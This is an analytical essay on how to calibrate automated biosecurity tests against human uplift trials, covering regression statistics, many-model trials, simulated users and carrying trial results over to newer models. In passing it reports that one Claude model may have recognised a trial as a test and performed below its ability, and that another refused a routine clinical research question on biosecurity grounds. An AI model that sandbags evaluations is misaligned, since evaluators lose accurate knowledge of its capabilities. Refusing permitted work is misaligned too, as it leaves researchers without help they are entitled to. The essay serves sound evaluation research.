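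A more direct approach is to build test questions from the records themselves. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a different benchmark from FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, does this with records from professional drug discovery and genomics. Each of its 20 tasks gives an agent the records that existed just before a laboratory made a decision, but not what the laboratory concluded or did next. The agent must commit to a next step, and graders compare its answer with the real decision on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria. Biologists check every task. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about two in five of the criteria.

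The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it. Researchers could add similar hints to the trial's cloning conversations. If a mid-2025 model gives the right fragments after one added sentence, such as a reminder to check which ends fit together, it had the ability but the novice didn't know how to bring it out. If it still gives the wrong fragments, a simple hint like that would not have helped the novice.

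A question built from a novice trial should come in several versions: one with complete information in an expert's words, one in the participant's own words, and one with an essential file missing. Comparing a model's scores across these versions would show how much its advice depends on the person asking. Unlike LabBench's professional records, the trial also covers a group of people who faced the same decision, and it records what each of them chose and whether they later succeeded.

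## Testing whether scores predict uplift across models

To test whether models with higher test scores generally give more uplift, researchers would have to measure uplift for many models. A trial of one model provides only one score and one uplift, so its transcripts can't show whether uplift rises with the score, although they can show why that model failed a particular novice.

### A trial with many models

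The design extends the two-arm trial. Researchers run every model on the automated test under the same conditions. They then randomly assign each participant to one of the models or to a control group, and everyone gets the same task, time limit and marking. Finally, the researchers fit a line through the results, with one point per model:

uplift = α + β × score + u + e

The slope β is the extra uplift per extra point on the test, and α sets the height of the line. The term u is how far a model's true uplift lies from the line, perhaps because the model explains things unusually well. The term e is the error from testing each model on a limited number of people.

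Recruiting more people per model reduces e but not u. An evaluator who wants to predict a new model's uplift has to know how large u usually is, and can learn that only by testing more models.

The existing biology trials don't have this structure. Participants in the 2025 laboratory trial and in the study by Zhang and colleagues could switch between models, so each study gives one result for a mix of models. METR's pilot did assign people to a particular model, but it used only two models, which is too few to test the relationship between scores and uplift because a straight line fits any two points perfectly.

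The trial should also test old and new models at the same time. Between a 2025 trial and a 2026 trial, the participants and the internet change along with the model. Participants shouldn't know which model they have, because its reputation could affect how much they trust it. Reflection AI used aliases for the two models in its novice trial.

SecureBio hopes that a few well-designed trials could be used to calibrate a much larger and cheaper monitoring system based on automated tests. This is plausible only if each trial covers many models.

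### Why five models are too few

A correlation measures how closely points follow a line, from −1 to 1. Suppose a trial of five models finds a correlation of 0.8 between test score and uplift. To calculate the uncertainty, statisticians convert the correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. Here z is 1.10 and its standard error is 0.71, so the 95% interval for z runs from −0.29 to 2.48. Converted back, the interval for the correlation runs from −0.28 to 0.99. The test could be almost perfect, or it could point slightly the wrong way.

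| Number of models | 95% interval around an observed correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.28 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 16 | 0.50 to 0.93 |
| 30 | 0.62 to 0.90 |

The formula doesn't include the number of participants, so spreading a million people over five models would leave the interval around 0.8 just as wide. Researchers would need about 16 models to exclude a true correlation below 0.5. With 77 people per model, as in the model arm of the 2025 laboratory trial, and one control group of the same size, the study would need about 1,300 people.

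The formula also treats the models as independent of one another, which they aren't, so the real uncertainty is greater than the table suggests.

The choice of models also matters, because a correlation depends on how widely the scores vary. If the true correlation is 0.9 across a broad range of models, it would be about 0.46 among models whose scores are a quarter as spread out, assuming the same scatter around the same regression line. Current models often score that close together. The 13 open-weight models that Reflection AI tested scored between 48% and 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, and the top five were within one point of each other. Ho and Berg found that most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk had saturated quickly, which leaves even less variation in scores.

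### How noisy trials make a good test look mediocre

Measurement error pulls the observed correlation towards zero. The size of the effect depends on reliability, which is the share of the variation between models' measured values that reflects real differences. The expected relation is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of uplift).

An automated test's reliability might be 0.95, but trials are much noisier. Suppose that models' true uplifts vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a variance of 25. In the earlier example with 100 people per arm, where 30% succeeded with the model and 20% without, the standard error of the uplift was about 6 points, a variance of 37. The reliability of the uplift is then 25 / (25 + 37), or 0.4. If the true correlation is 0.9, researchers should expect to observe

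0.9 × √(0.95 × 0.4) = 0.55.

The test would seem to account for 31% of the variation in uplift when it really accounts for 81%.

If the trials use one shared control group instead of separate ones, any error in the control score shifts every model's uplift by the same amount, which doesn't affect the correlation. In this example, sharing a control group raises the reliability of the uplift to 0.54 and the expected correlation to 0.65.

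Researchers can also correct for noise by dividing the observed correlation by the square root in the formula, which turns 0.55 back into 0.9. But the division widens the interval, and with only a few models they won't know the reliability of the uplift very well either.

If the number of participants is fixed, testing more models leaves fewer people per model, so each uplift estimate is noisier. The next table shows this effect for 600 assisted participants divided among the models, plus a shared control group, assuming the true correlation is 0.9 and about 30% of assisted participants succeed.

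| Models | People per model | Expected correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 0.67 | −0.52 to 0.98 |
| 12 | 50 | 0.54 | −0.05 to 0.85 |
| 24 | 25 | 0.42 | 0.02 to 0.70 |

Spreading people over more models lowers the expected correlation between test scores and measured uplift, but makes the estimate much more precise. Only the trial with 24 models would probably show that the test predicts uplift at all. The usual instinct is instead to give each model a group large enough to produce a clear result by itself.

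### Test scores rise together

Even a strong correlation across many models might have little to do with biology, because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) introduces BenchPress, a method that predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from its known ones. BenchPress predicted the missing scores of 27 newly released models with a median error of 4.83 points, using five known scores per model and otherwise only data from before that model's release.

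If uplift rises with a virology score, it will probably also rise with mathematics and coding scores, and with release date. As long as developers keep making models that are better at everything, any of these measures would put the models in roughly the right order. But if a developer filters virology out of the training data, or someone trains an open-weight model on virology papers, the virology score changes while the other measures don't. The fitted line can't show whether uplift would change with it.

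Researchers could add a mathematics score to the regression and ask whether the virology score still predicts uplift among models that are equally good at mathematics. This needs a great many models. Suppose each score has a correlation of 0.8 with uplift and the two have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. The correlation between virology and uplift, after allowing for mathematics, is

(0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.9²)) = 0.31.

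With 20 models, the 95% interval around that figure runs from −0.17 to 0.67. To exclude zero, researchers would need 43.

A better approach is to choose models that differ in virology knowledge but not in general ability, such as two versions of one model trained with and without virology papers. The two versions should help novices equally if general ability drives uplift, but not if virology knowledge does. Testing a few pairs like this could be more informative than testing dozens of ordinary models.

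Reflection AI's trial happened to include two models that scored about the same on two tests but differed on two broader ones. Its Beam model scored slightly higher than Kimi K3 on the virology test (52% against 50.5%) and the pathogen test (61% against 60%). Kimi K3 scored much higher on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (59.3% against 48.5%) and on World-Class Biology, a set of open-ended research questions (47.9% against 37.9%). Novices using Kimi K3 also scored higher on average than those using Beam, which fits the results of the broader tests better than those of the virology and pathogen tests.

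This is far too little evidence to prefer those tests, because a single participant earned most of the Kimi group's points. Refusals could also explain the difference, since on a separate test of dangerous requests Beam refused 64.6% and Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. But two current models can rank differently on different biology tests, as this pair does, so it matters which test evaluators calibrate.

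### Four experiments with many models

Researchers outside biology have randomly assigned people to many models. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), professional translators were given one of 13 models or none. Merali did the same with consultants, data analysts and managers in a 2025 paper of the same title. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), people read political messages written by 24 models. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), people discussed politics with one of 19 models.

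The main predictor in all four is model size rather than test score. The table gives the change in the human outcome for a tenfold increase in model size. Size means number of parameters for the political messages and training compute for the others.

| Experiment | People | Outcome | Change per tenfold increase (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 300 | Grade out of 7 | +0.25 (0.19 to 0.31) |
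| Professional tasks | Over 500 | Grade out of 7, analytical tasks | −0.03 (−0.33 to 0.27) |
| Political messages | 25,982 | Attitude change, percentage points | +2.9 (1.5 to 4.3) |
| Political conversations | 76,977 | Attitude change, percentage points | +1.6 (1.1 to 2.1) |

### Translators and other professionals

The translators worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text without help, then five more either with an assigned model or alone, at about ten minutes per text. Three experienced professionals graded the results. For each tenfold increase in the model's training compute, translators worked 12.3% faster and got better grades.

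Translators who had been slow on the unaided text saved 21.1% of their time per tenfold increase, compared with 4.9% for the fast ones. A curve fitted to novices would therefore poorly predict how much experts gain from a better model, and vice versa.

The translation results are probably less certain than their intervals suggest. Merali's regression tables list about 1,400 translations as separate observations and report no adjustment for the fact that they came from only 13 models. If a model was unusually good at Hindi for its size, all its users would benefit, so their results would be correlated. If just 2% of the remaining variation came from such differences between models, then with about 107 translations per model, the standard errors should be about 1.8 times as large. The result for grades would still be clearly significant after this correction, but the result for speed would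 no longer be statistically significant. Anyone analysing a misuse trial with many models should include this correction from the start.

In the second experiment, Merali also had the models do the analytical tasks alone, and the same kind of expert graded their work. The grade rose by 0.51 for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models scored above 6 out of 7. People without a model averaged 3.52, and people with one averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had. People improved the weakest models' work but made the strongest models' work worse. Chang and colleagues found a milder version of this with exam questions, where a 25-point gap between two models shrank once people used them.

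For misuse tests, this is the most worrying of the four results. The model-alone score nearly doubled from the weakest models to the strongest, while uplift stayed at about 0.8 of a grade. Anyone who submitted the best model's answer unchanged would have scored 6, but a calibration based on these data would have a slope of about zero, and an evaluator might conclude from it that better models aren't more dangerous.

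Merali suggests that people stop once their work seems good enough. The experiment doubled the pay for any grade of 5 or above, so participants had little reason to aim for a 6 or 7. An attacker whose plan fails unless every step is right has different incentives. The participants also had a plain text chatbot with few tools, so the result may not hold for agents.

Merali's headline result is that each year of model progress cuts working time by 8%, but some of that slope may just be the difference between having a model and not having one. The fit includes people who had no model and treats them as if they had used one from November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Among people who had a model, a tenfold increase in compute went with about 6% less time, and chance could easily explain that reduction (P = 0.31). A misuse study would make the same mistake if it entered its control group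 as a model with a test score of zero.

### Persuasion experiments

The 2024 persuasion experiment comes closest to calibrating an automated score. The researchers trained the open-weight models on the same instructions so that the models differed mainly in size. They also included two commercial models. Each model wrote messages of about 200 words on ten American political issues. Participants read one message or none, then gave their opinion.

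The analysis allowed models' true persuasiveness to vary around the fitted line, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point (the typical size of u in the earlier formula). Even someone who knew the line exactly could therefore predict a new model's effect only to within about 2 points either way, when the average effect was 5.8 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tested whether features of the messages could explain why larger models persuaded more. They measured length, readability, vocabulary, and moral and emotional language. They also gave each message a "task completion" score out of 3, based on whether it was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Only task completion reliably predicted persuasion. Once they included it in the analysis, model size no longer made a significant difference.

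This resembles the last of the Prentice criteria, under which knowing the treatment doesn't improve predictions of the outcome once the surrogate is known. It doesn't prove that the criterion is met, because the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance and could have missed a small remaining effect of model size. The score was also of little use for the newest models, which all had full marks. A biology test could likewise explain very well why old models gave no uplift, but fail to separate the models that developers are about to release.

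In the 2025 experiment, British adults had conversations with the models that averaged about nine minutes. When the researchers gave open-weight models identical chat training, each tenfold increase in compute raised persuasion by 1.8 points. Among models that companies had trained using their own methods, the estimate was only 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the fitted line predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute.

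A relation between test scores and uplift that holds within one family of models may disappear among commercial models. Misuse researchers will be tempted to use a family of open-weight models, because they can get many sizes with similar training and without filters. The relation they find could be real but of little use for predicting uplift from the next OpenAI or Anthropic model.

The number of factual claims models made in conversation, true or false, predicted their persuasiveness better than model size did. Hackenburg and colleagues found that this number explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions they tested, and 75% among the company-trained models. Much of the counting was automated, and the automated counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

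An equivalent for biology might be how often a model gives novices a correct next step. But the researchers counted claims in conversations with real participants, so an evaluator who wants to use such a measure before release needs conversations between the new model and either people or a simulated user. Persuasion is also an easier case than laboratory work, because participants only had to change their minds, not carry out the model's instructions.

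### Anthropic's biology trials as a series

In biology, Anthropic has run the nearest thing to a set of comparable trials, testing several generations of Claude with people. In its early trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, with or without Claude. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that the Claude Opus 4 trial used groups of eight to ten people, hired through two contractors, and that the consultancy Deloitte applied a detailed marking scheme. The institute listed no uplift trials at the six other developers it reviewed.

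In other trials, the participants' task was to write a protocol for reconstructing a virus. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) lists several of Anthropic's results alongside approximate scores on the Virology Capabilities Test.

| Model | Release | Virology test | Trial result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | about 35% | 1.82 times the control score |
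| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 38% | 1.97 times the control score |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 42% | Slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, with more critical errors |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Not reported | No plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed |

Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, had a ratio of 1.32 on reconstructing a virus, so the first three ratios rise in order of release. Opus 4.6 then had a higher test score but apparently gave less uplift. Anterola and colleagues warn that both the rise to 1.97 and the later dip may be noise, since the samples were small and the ratios had no confidence intervals. They also suggest that Opus 4.6 may have recognised the trial as a test and performed below its ability.

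A rough calculation supports the first warning. If each group had ten people and individual scores had a standard deviation of half the group's average, the 95% interval around a ratio of 1.82 would run from about 1.2 to 2.8. To tell 1.82 from 1.97, Anthropic would have needed about 600 people in each group.

Larger groups wouldn't make the series fit for a regression, because almost everything else changed too:

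- **Task.** Planning how to acquire a weapon, writing a protocol for a virus and planning a whole attack call for different knowledge. On Anterola and colleagues' reckoning, the virology test bears on one of six stages of an attack, while Anthropic's expert trials cover almost all of them.
- **Participants.** Some trials used people hired through contractors, while others used biologists with doctorates, who start from a higher level and may gain more or less from the same model.
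- **Grading.** Two of the results are ratios of scores, one is a comparison with the previous model, and one is a judgement about whether any plan would work. No formula converts one into another.
- **Control group.** In trials for the Mythos Preview system card, biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 with access to a model and 0.37 without, a ratio of 1.7. If the control group had scored 0.45, the same assisted score would have given a ratio of 1.4.

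The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) likewise concludes that, across the field, uplift estimates from written tests, computer tasks and laboratory work should not be compared directly.

The automated scores are also unreliable. Anterola and colleagues put GPT-4o at about 30% on the virology test, but Cai had reported that it matched the median virologist, and the virologists averaged about 22%. An error of that size would be larger than the three-point difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues' table also pairs GPT-4o with a RAND trial that found no significant uplift. RAND published that trial in January 2024, months before OpenAI released GPT-4o, so the trial tested older models.

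Anthropic could make the series much more useful by giving some participants in each new trial the Claude model from the previous trial, with the same task and graders. Researchers could then use the shared model to link the trials' results, even if the participants changed.

### No published fit in biology

No one appears to have published a regression of measured uplift on test scores across models in biology. SecureBio describes the link between test performance and potential harm as poorly understood. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common danger threshold for biology but concluded that the available evidence was too limited to set a numerical one.

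Anterola and colleagues produced illustrative thresholds for cyberattacks, where automated tests are closer to the real activity. Their main evidence of capability comes from a test in which AI agents attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, so evaluators can count how many steps a model completes. But the agents work without a human user, and Anterola and colleagues chose the attack success rates in their calculation themselves. No published study that fits test scores to human trial results has turned up in cybersecurity either.

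## Building automated tests that include a simulated user

Running human trials on many models is expensive, so evaluators have good reason to make automated tests more like trials. The closer a test's score is to the assisted score, the less calibration has to correct it. From least to most expensive, evaluators can let the model answer in free text, prompt it as novices would, grade complete plans, or have a second model play the user.

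Each option captures different terms of the interaction gap: the loss from users' prompts (m − q), the loss when users reject right answers (q(1 − r)), and the gain from users' own right answers ((1 − q)f).

### Free-text answers

Letting the model answer freely requires almost no extra resources, and on Chang and colleagues' exam questions it halved the error in predicting assisted scores. It captures none of the three terms, since no user is involved, but it makes m more realistic because chatbot users normally let the model work through the problem.

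A stricter version also removes the answer options. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, tested seven models on which software tool suits a given purpose in biology. In one format the models chose from a list of 53 tools, and in the other they named one themselves. On questions about what a tool does, every model scored slightly higher with the list.

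Accuracy fell further when the questions described a goal, even for models that refused almost nothing. These were different questions and may simply have been harder. But someone with a problem to solve is more likely to describe a goal than to ask what a tool does.

### Prompts at several levels of knowledge

To estimate the loss from poor prompts, evaluators can ask each question in both experts' and novices' words, then weight the scores by how often real users write each kind of prompt. Suppose 20% of novices ask a complete question, 50% leave out a detail and 30% ask something related but different. If the model gives the right answer 90%, 60% and 20% of the time respectively, then

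q = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 54%.

An ordinary benchmark would report 90%. The result depends heavily on the three shares, and only records of real users can supply them.

Lee and colleagues wrote prompts at several levels of detail to imitate users with increasing knowledge of biology. AI agents had to operate two research programs, one that scores mutations in proteins and one that designs new proteins. The lowest level gave a basic description of the task and the minimum information. Each higher level kept everything from the levels below and added more, starting with suggestions on how to approach the task and then biological details.

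Giving agents more biological detail did not reliably improve their performance. It generally helped them redesign a harmless fluorescent protein, but many models seemed to do worse with it on a more complicated protein. Lee and colleagues think the details didn't address the agents' mistakes, which were often errors in calculation or data handling. They conclude that even someone who knows a lot of biology may struggle to predict what information an agent needs.

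This doesn't mean novices would do as well as experts. Even the lowest level supplied the information the task required, which a novice might leave out, and Lee and colleagues caution that real users may prompt differently. Each prompt also began a new conversation in which nobody replied to the agent, and the software ended an attempt at the first refusal, whereas a person could ask again. Lee and colleagues also suspect that a diligent user, even one new to the program, would have caught many of the agents' mistakes. The test therefore left out most of the ways users can worsen results and much of what they do to improve them.

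### Complete plans

Novices often don't know what to ask next, so a helpful model has to tell them things they didn't ask about. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for this with long-form tasks, in which the model receives a high-level goal and must write full instructions for reaching it. Pencharz and colleagues designed these tasks as an automated substitute for an uplift trial. They expect a perfect answer would take a human expert several hours to write.

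A second model scores each plan from 0 to 10. Each score includes all the requirements of the scores below it, and a plan that scores under 5 lacks something essential. A plan that misses one early requirement scores low however good the rest is, so the grader also gives partial credit for individual items. The grader scores each plan ten times, and the evaluators take the median.

In the published example, models had to plan the genetic modification of a petunia, and the grader passed 86% of the plans by OpenAI's o1-preview as feasible. To check the grader, two experts marked a random sample of the plans it had passed, and they marked down more than 70% of them. A common reason was that the grader had accepted a generic component where the rubric required a specific one. If every lower mark made a plan infeasible, and o1-preview's plans were marked down at the same rate, only about 26% of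 its plans should have passed.

Grading each plan ten times doesn't solve this problem, because taking the median removes random errors but not consistent leniency. The experts also saw only plans that had passed, so they couldn't find good plans that the grader had failed. Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when a plan uses a valid method that the rubric doesn't list.

Elaborate instructions are unlikely to fix the grading. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of getting a model to grade open-ended answers, including answers to two sets of biology tasks. A single plain rubric worked best, and its average error was 9 to 25 percentage points lower than the baseline graders'. It sometimes matched non-expert human graders, but Dev and colleagues still advise checking any grader against subject experts.

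AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that AISI later used two grading models and verified selected plans in a real laboratory. It also found that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with those who had only the internet. Long-form tasks are probably a good proxy for this kind of result, since people and models produce the same kind of document. They are a weaker proxy for laboratory success because they involve no trial and error, as Pencharz and colleagues point out.

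The follow-up messages in the original tasks were either fixed requests to improve the plan or criticisms by a copy of the model being tested. Neither resembles a message from someone who has misunderstood a step. Pencharz and colleagues hoped to use real troubleshooting questions from trial participants instead. They also proposed counting "nudges", the hints that a critic with the rubric must give before the plan is perfect. That count would measure how much expert help the model needs, but a novice can't give such hints.

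### A second model as the user

In the most expensive option, one model plays a user with a task to complete, and the model being tested replies until the simulated user submits an answer. In principle, this captures the whole interaction gap, because a simulated user can leave out information, reject a right answer or correct a wrong one.

Chang and colleagues built such a simulator by training GPT-4o on conversations from their exam study. It writes an opening message, and after each reply it either writes another message or submits an answer. Each user message in the real conversations served as one training example, as did each final answer. The training conversations covered 237 questions. The researchers then had the simulator hold ten new conversations about each of the other 159 questions and compared its accuracy with real users' accuracy on the same questions.

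The table shows how well each method's accuracy on the held-out questions correlated with that of real users.

| Method | Users of GPT-4o | Users of Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, letter only | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Training the simulator raised the correlation by 22 points for GPT-4o and 26 for Llama. It also reduced the average error from 19 to 15 percentage points for GPT-4o and from 23 to 17 for Llama. Before training, the simulator rarely made human mistakes, so it greatly overestimated how well people would do.

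Without training, the simulator predicted real users' accuracy worse than the model's own free-text answers did. With training, it outperformed the free-text answers by 14 points for GPT-4o but only 4 for Llama, and with 124 usable questions, a 4-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The test was also easier than the task evaluators face. Chang and colleagues tested on held-out questions, but the training and test conversations came from the same pool of people using the same two models. Before a release, an evaluator needs to predict how well people will do with a model none of them has used.

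In the Oxford medical trial, simulated patients didn't reproduce the failures of real patients, so a test using only simulated patients would have missed the trial's main finding.

### Too competent, too uniform and too cooperative

A language model that plays a novice still has an expert's knowledge. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) compared real pupils with models told to answer like them. The pupils averaged 69% on a reading test, while the models scored 96% to 99%. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls this problem competence leakage.

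Leakage raises f, the chance that the user gets the right answer without the model's help. In the earlier invented example, q was 75%, r was 90% and f was 10%, which gave an assisted score of 70%. If the simulated user can answer 80% of the questions unaided, the assisted score rises to 87.5%, more than the model's own 85%. The same simulated user would still score 80% with a model that never gave a right answer, so good and bad models would look almost equally helpful.

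Evaluators can check for leakage by pairing the simulated user with a chatbot that gives no useful help. The simulated user should then score about the same as human controls. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) uses another check, in which a simulated user rates a real but obscure item and an invented one with a similar name. Someone who knows nothing about the real item should rate both about the same.

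Simulated users also vary too little. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers who wanted to change a flight or return an order. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Variation matters in uplift trials because a few able people may account for most of the successes. So few people succeeded in the 2025 laboratory trial that 153 copies of an average novice might all have failed.

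Giving each simulated user a different background can make their behavior depend too heavily on that background. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared simulated answers to opinion surveys with real ones. For some questions, a person's politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in real answers but up to 67% in simulated ones. A simulator might similarly exaggerate the difference between a biology student and an English student.

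Finally, simulated users are too cooperative. In the customer-service study, they gave more complete information at the start than real people did and complained less when something went wrong. The AI agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. In an uplift test, complete prompts would raise q, and a user who rarely objects would probably accept more of the model's right answers, raising r.

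How much people trust a model is hard to simulate, even for a single decision. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) compared simulated users with published data on people who saw the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Even the most accurate simulated user in their main comparison was off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Another ranked the conditions in nearly the right order but was off by 30.9 points, so a simulator that ranks conditions well may still be useless for estimating the size of uplift.

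These failures usually make the assisted score too high, but evaluators can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) found errors in both directions. On the hardest group of customer-service tasks, an agent succeeded 31% of the time with American users and never with simulated ones. On a moderately difficult group, it succeeded 39% of the time with American users and 60% with simulated ones. Part of this pattern is an artefact of grouping tasks by the same simulated results, which made tasks that failed through bad luck look harder than they were. But the choice of simulator also mattered. Over the full set of retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67% of the time when one Claude model simulated the user and 76% when another did.

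### Attempts to make simulators more realistic

Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models don't reliably make better simulated users, as did Chen and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues also tried telling a simulator to avoid the faults they had found. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall match with people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and its predictions of the agent's success got worse.

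Training the simulator on real conversations is more promising. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) introduces a small trained simulator that costs $0.11 per 100 valid conversations, compared with $205.20 for a prompted GPT-5.6 Sol. A conversation is valid if the simulated user stays on task and sounds natural. Only 46% of the trained simulator's conversations were valid, though.

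A simulated user also needs to make the mistakes real users make, not just sound like them. Judges trying to tell a simulator called TRACER from real users were right 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing, but this doesn't show that its simulated users would make the same mistakes as people. For measuring uplift, a simulator that sounds unnatural but fails on the same tasks as novices would be more useful than a convincing one that succeeds on all of them.

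Simulated studies can predict human ones in some settings. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) tested AI interviewers on simulated and real interviewees, and the two sets of results correlated at 0.74 or higher on 10 of 12 measures. But interviewees don't have to find a right answer, so competence leakage is less of a problem in interviews than in an uplift test.

### Validating a simulator on the next trial

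No one appears to have published a simulated novice that predicts the result of a biology uplift trial. To find out whether one can, researchers could fit a simulator on one trial and use it to predict the next:

1. **Fit the simulator on a completed trial.** Hong and colleagues kept detailed logs of participants' searches and prompting in the 2025 laboratory trial, and Zhang and colleagues catalogued 28 behaviours of novices using models. Researchers should set aside some participants and tasks to check the fit. If possible, they should also set aside a whole model.
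2. **Check how it behaves with good and bad assistants.** *ConvApparel* (2026) does this with shopping assistants, and simulators trained on real conversations coped better with an unfamiliar assistant than prompted ones. For uplift, researchers could use an old model, a new one and a chatbot that gives no help.
3. **Freeze the simulator and register its predictions.** The researchers should predict the assisted score for each task in the next trial, along with behaviour such as how often people reject right answers. The model that plays the user must come from before the trial's results were public, or it might have learned them in training.
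4. **Take the control score from people.** A simulated control participant would bring the language model's own knowledge to the task. The new trial's control arm avoids this problem, and it also keeps errors in predicting the controls out of the test.
5. **Register simpler predictions too.** These could include the model's free-text score, an estimate that assumes the captured gain stays the same, and the previous trial's uplift. Human forecasts are another good comparison, since Parry and colleagues have already collected them before a trial's results were known.
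6. **Compare all the predictions with the result.** The simulator is worth its cost only if it comes closer than the cheaper methods. Researchers should report separately whether it ranked the models correctly and how far it was from the size of the uplift.

One trial result may not be enough to choose between simulators' predictions. If 77 people use a model and 30% succeed, the 95% confidence interval extends about 10 percentage points either way, so predictions of 27% and 35% would both fit. A trial with many tasks or several models is a better test, because a simulator that predicts one result correctly by luck is unlikely to predict them all.

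A simulator for laboratory work should predict only what people decide or write, such as which materials they choose, because it can't reproduce their manual errors. After comparing the simulator's predictions with the results of a new trial, researchers can add that trial's conversations to the training data and predict the next trial's results.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare systems broadly between trials, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. If the systems rank differently with people, evaluators should stop relying on the simulator's ranking.

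## Applying an old trial's result to a newer model

Human trials go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that since February 2024, the leading model on one broad measure of capability has stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks. The 2025 laboratory trial took eight weeks to run, and by the time Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all released successors to the models that participants mostly used. Evaluators therefore have to decide which of a trial's conclusions still hold for models that nobody has tested with people.

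### Why positive results carry forward and null results don't

A reader of SecureBio's essay on the evidence hierarchy argues that if one model gave uplift, its successor presumably does too, so the remaining question is whether the safeguards work. This is a reasonable default, but it depends on four premises:

- The original uplift was real. Small trials that find a large effect tend to exaggerate it.
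- The successor is at least as good at whatever helped people, not just better on average. Anthropic's trials apparently found Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, despite its higher virology score.
- People can still get the help, which depends on the safeguards and the interface.
- People without the model haven't caught up. If they have, uplift falls even though assisted novices are as capable as before.

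Safeguards are the clearest exception. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (September 2026) compared six models on a routine research question about preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. A molecular biologist scored Opus 5's answer at 75% and the best open-weight answers at 85%. The comparison used only one question, but it shows how a trial of public products could find less uplift from a more capable model. Evaluators applying an old result to a newer model should state whether their claim is about the model's ability or about the product with its filters on. The 2025 trial was run with the filters off, so its result is evidence about ability.

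A new interface can also reduce uplift. The o1 model's long answers slowed people down in the Los Alamos pilot, and a successor that gave even longer answers could be less useful to a beginner, even with more biology knowledge.

A trial that found no uplift from one model does not by itself show whether a stronger model would provide any. Suppose a task requires five correct decisions in a row, and novices follow the model's advice on each. If the model is right 50% of the time, novices get all five right in 3% of cases. At 70% accuracy, they succeed in 17% of cases, and at 90%, in 59%. The first 20-point gain in accuracy raises their success rate by 14 points, and the second raises it by 42. A trial could therefore find no uplift for novices using the first model, even though the third would help them substantially.

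If a fully elicited model gave no dangerous uplift, a weaker model with the same tools presumably doesn't either. Drawing this conclusion requires a trial large enough to rule out a dangerous effect, and the 2025 trial couldn't rule out a doubling of the success rate on its core tasks. SecureBio considers wrongly ruling out a danger far worse than a false alarm, which is a reason to demand more evidence before extending a null result to another model than before extending a positive one.

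### Linking models through shared tests

Evaluators can run the same test on a new model and the one in the trial to judge how far apart their capabilities are. This often doesn't work because the old test is too easy for the new model or the developer has withdrawn the old model. Evaluators can then compare the two models indirectly, through models in between.

Suppose model A, from the trial, scores 40% on an old test and model B scores 60%. On a harder test, B scores 30% and C, the new model, scores 50%. Nobody has run A and C on the same test. Adding the two 20-point differences would be wrong, because a point means different things on different tests and at different heights on the scale. A common solution is to convert each score p to log odds:

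L = ln(p / (1 − p)).

L rises by 0.81 from A to B and by 0.85 from B to C. If the two tests separate strong models from weak ones equally well, C is 1.66 above A on the common scale and would score about 78% on the old test.

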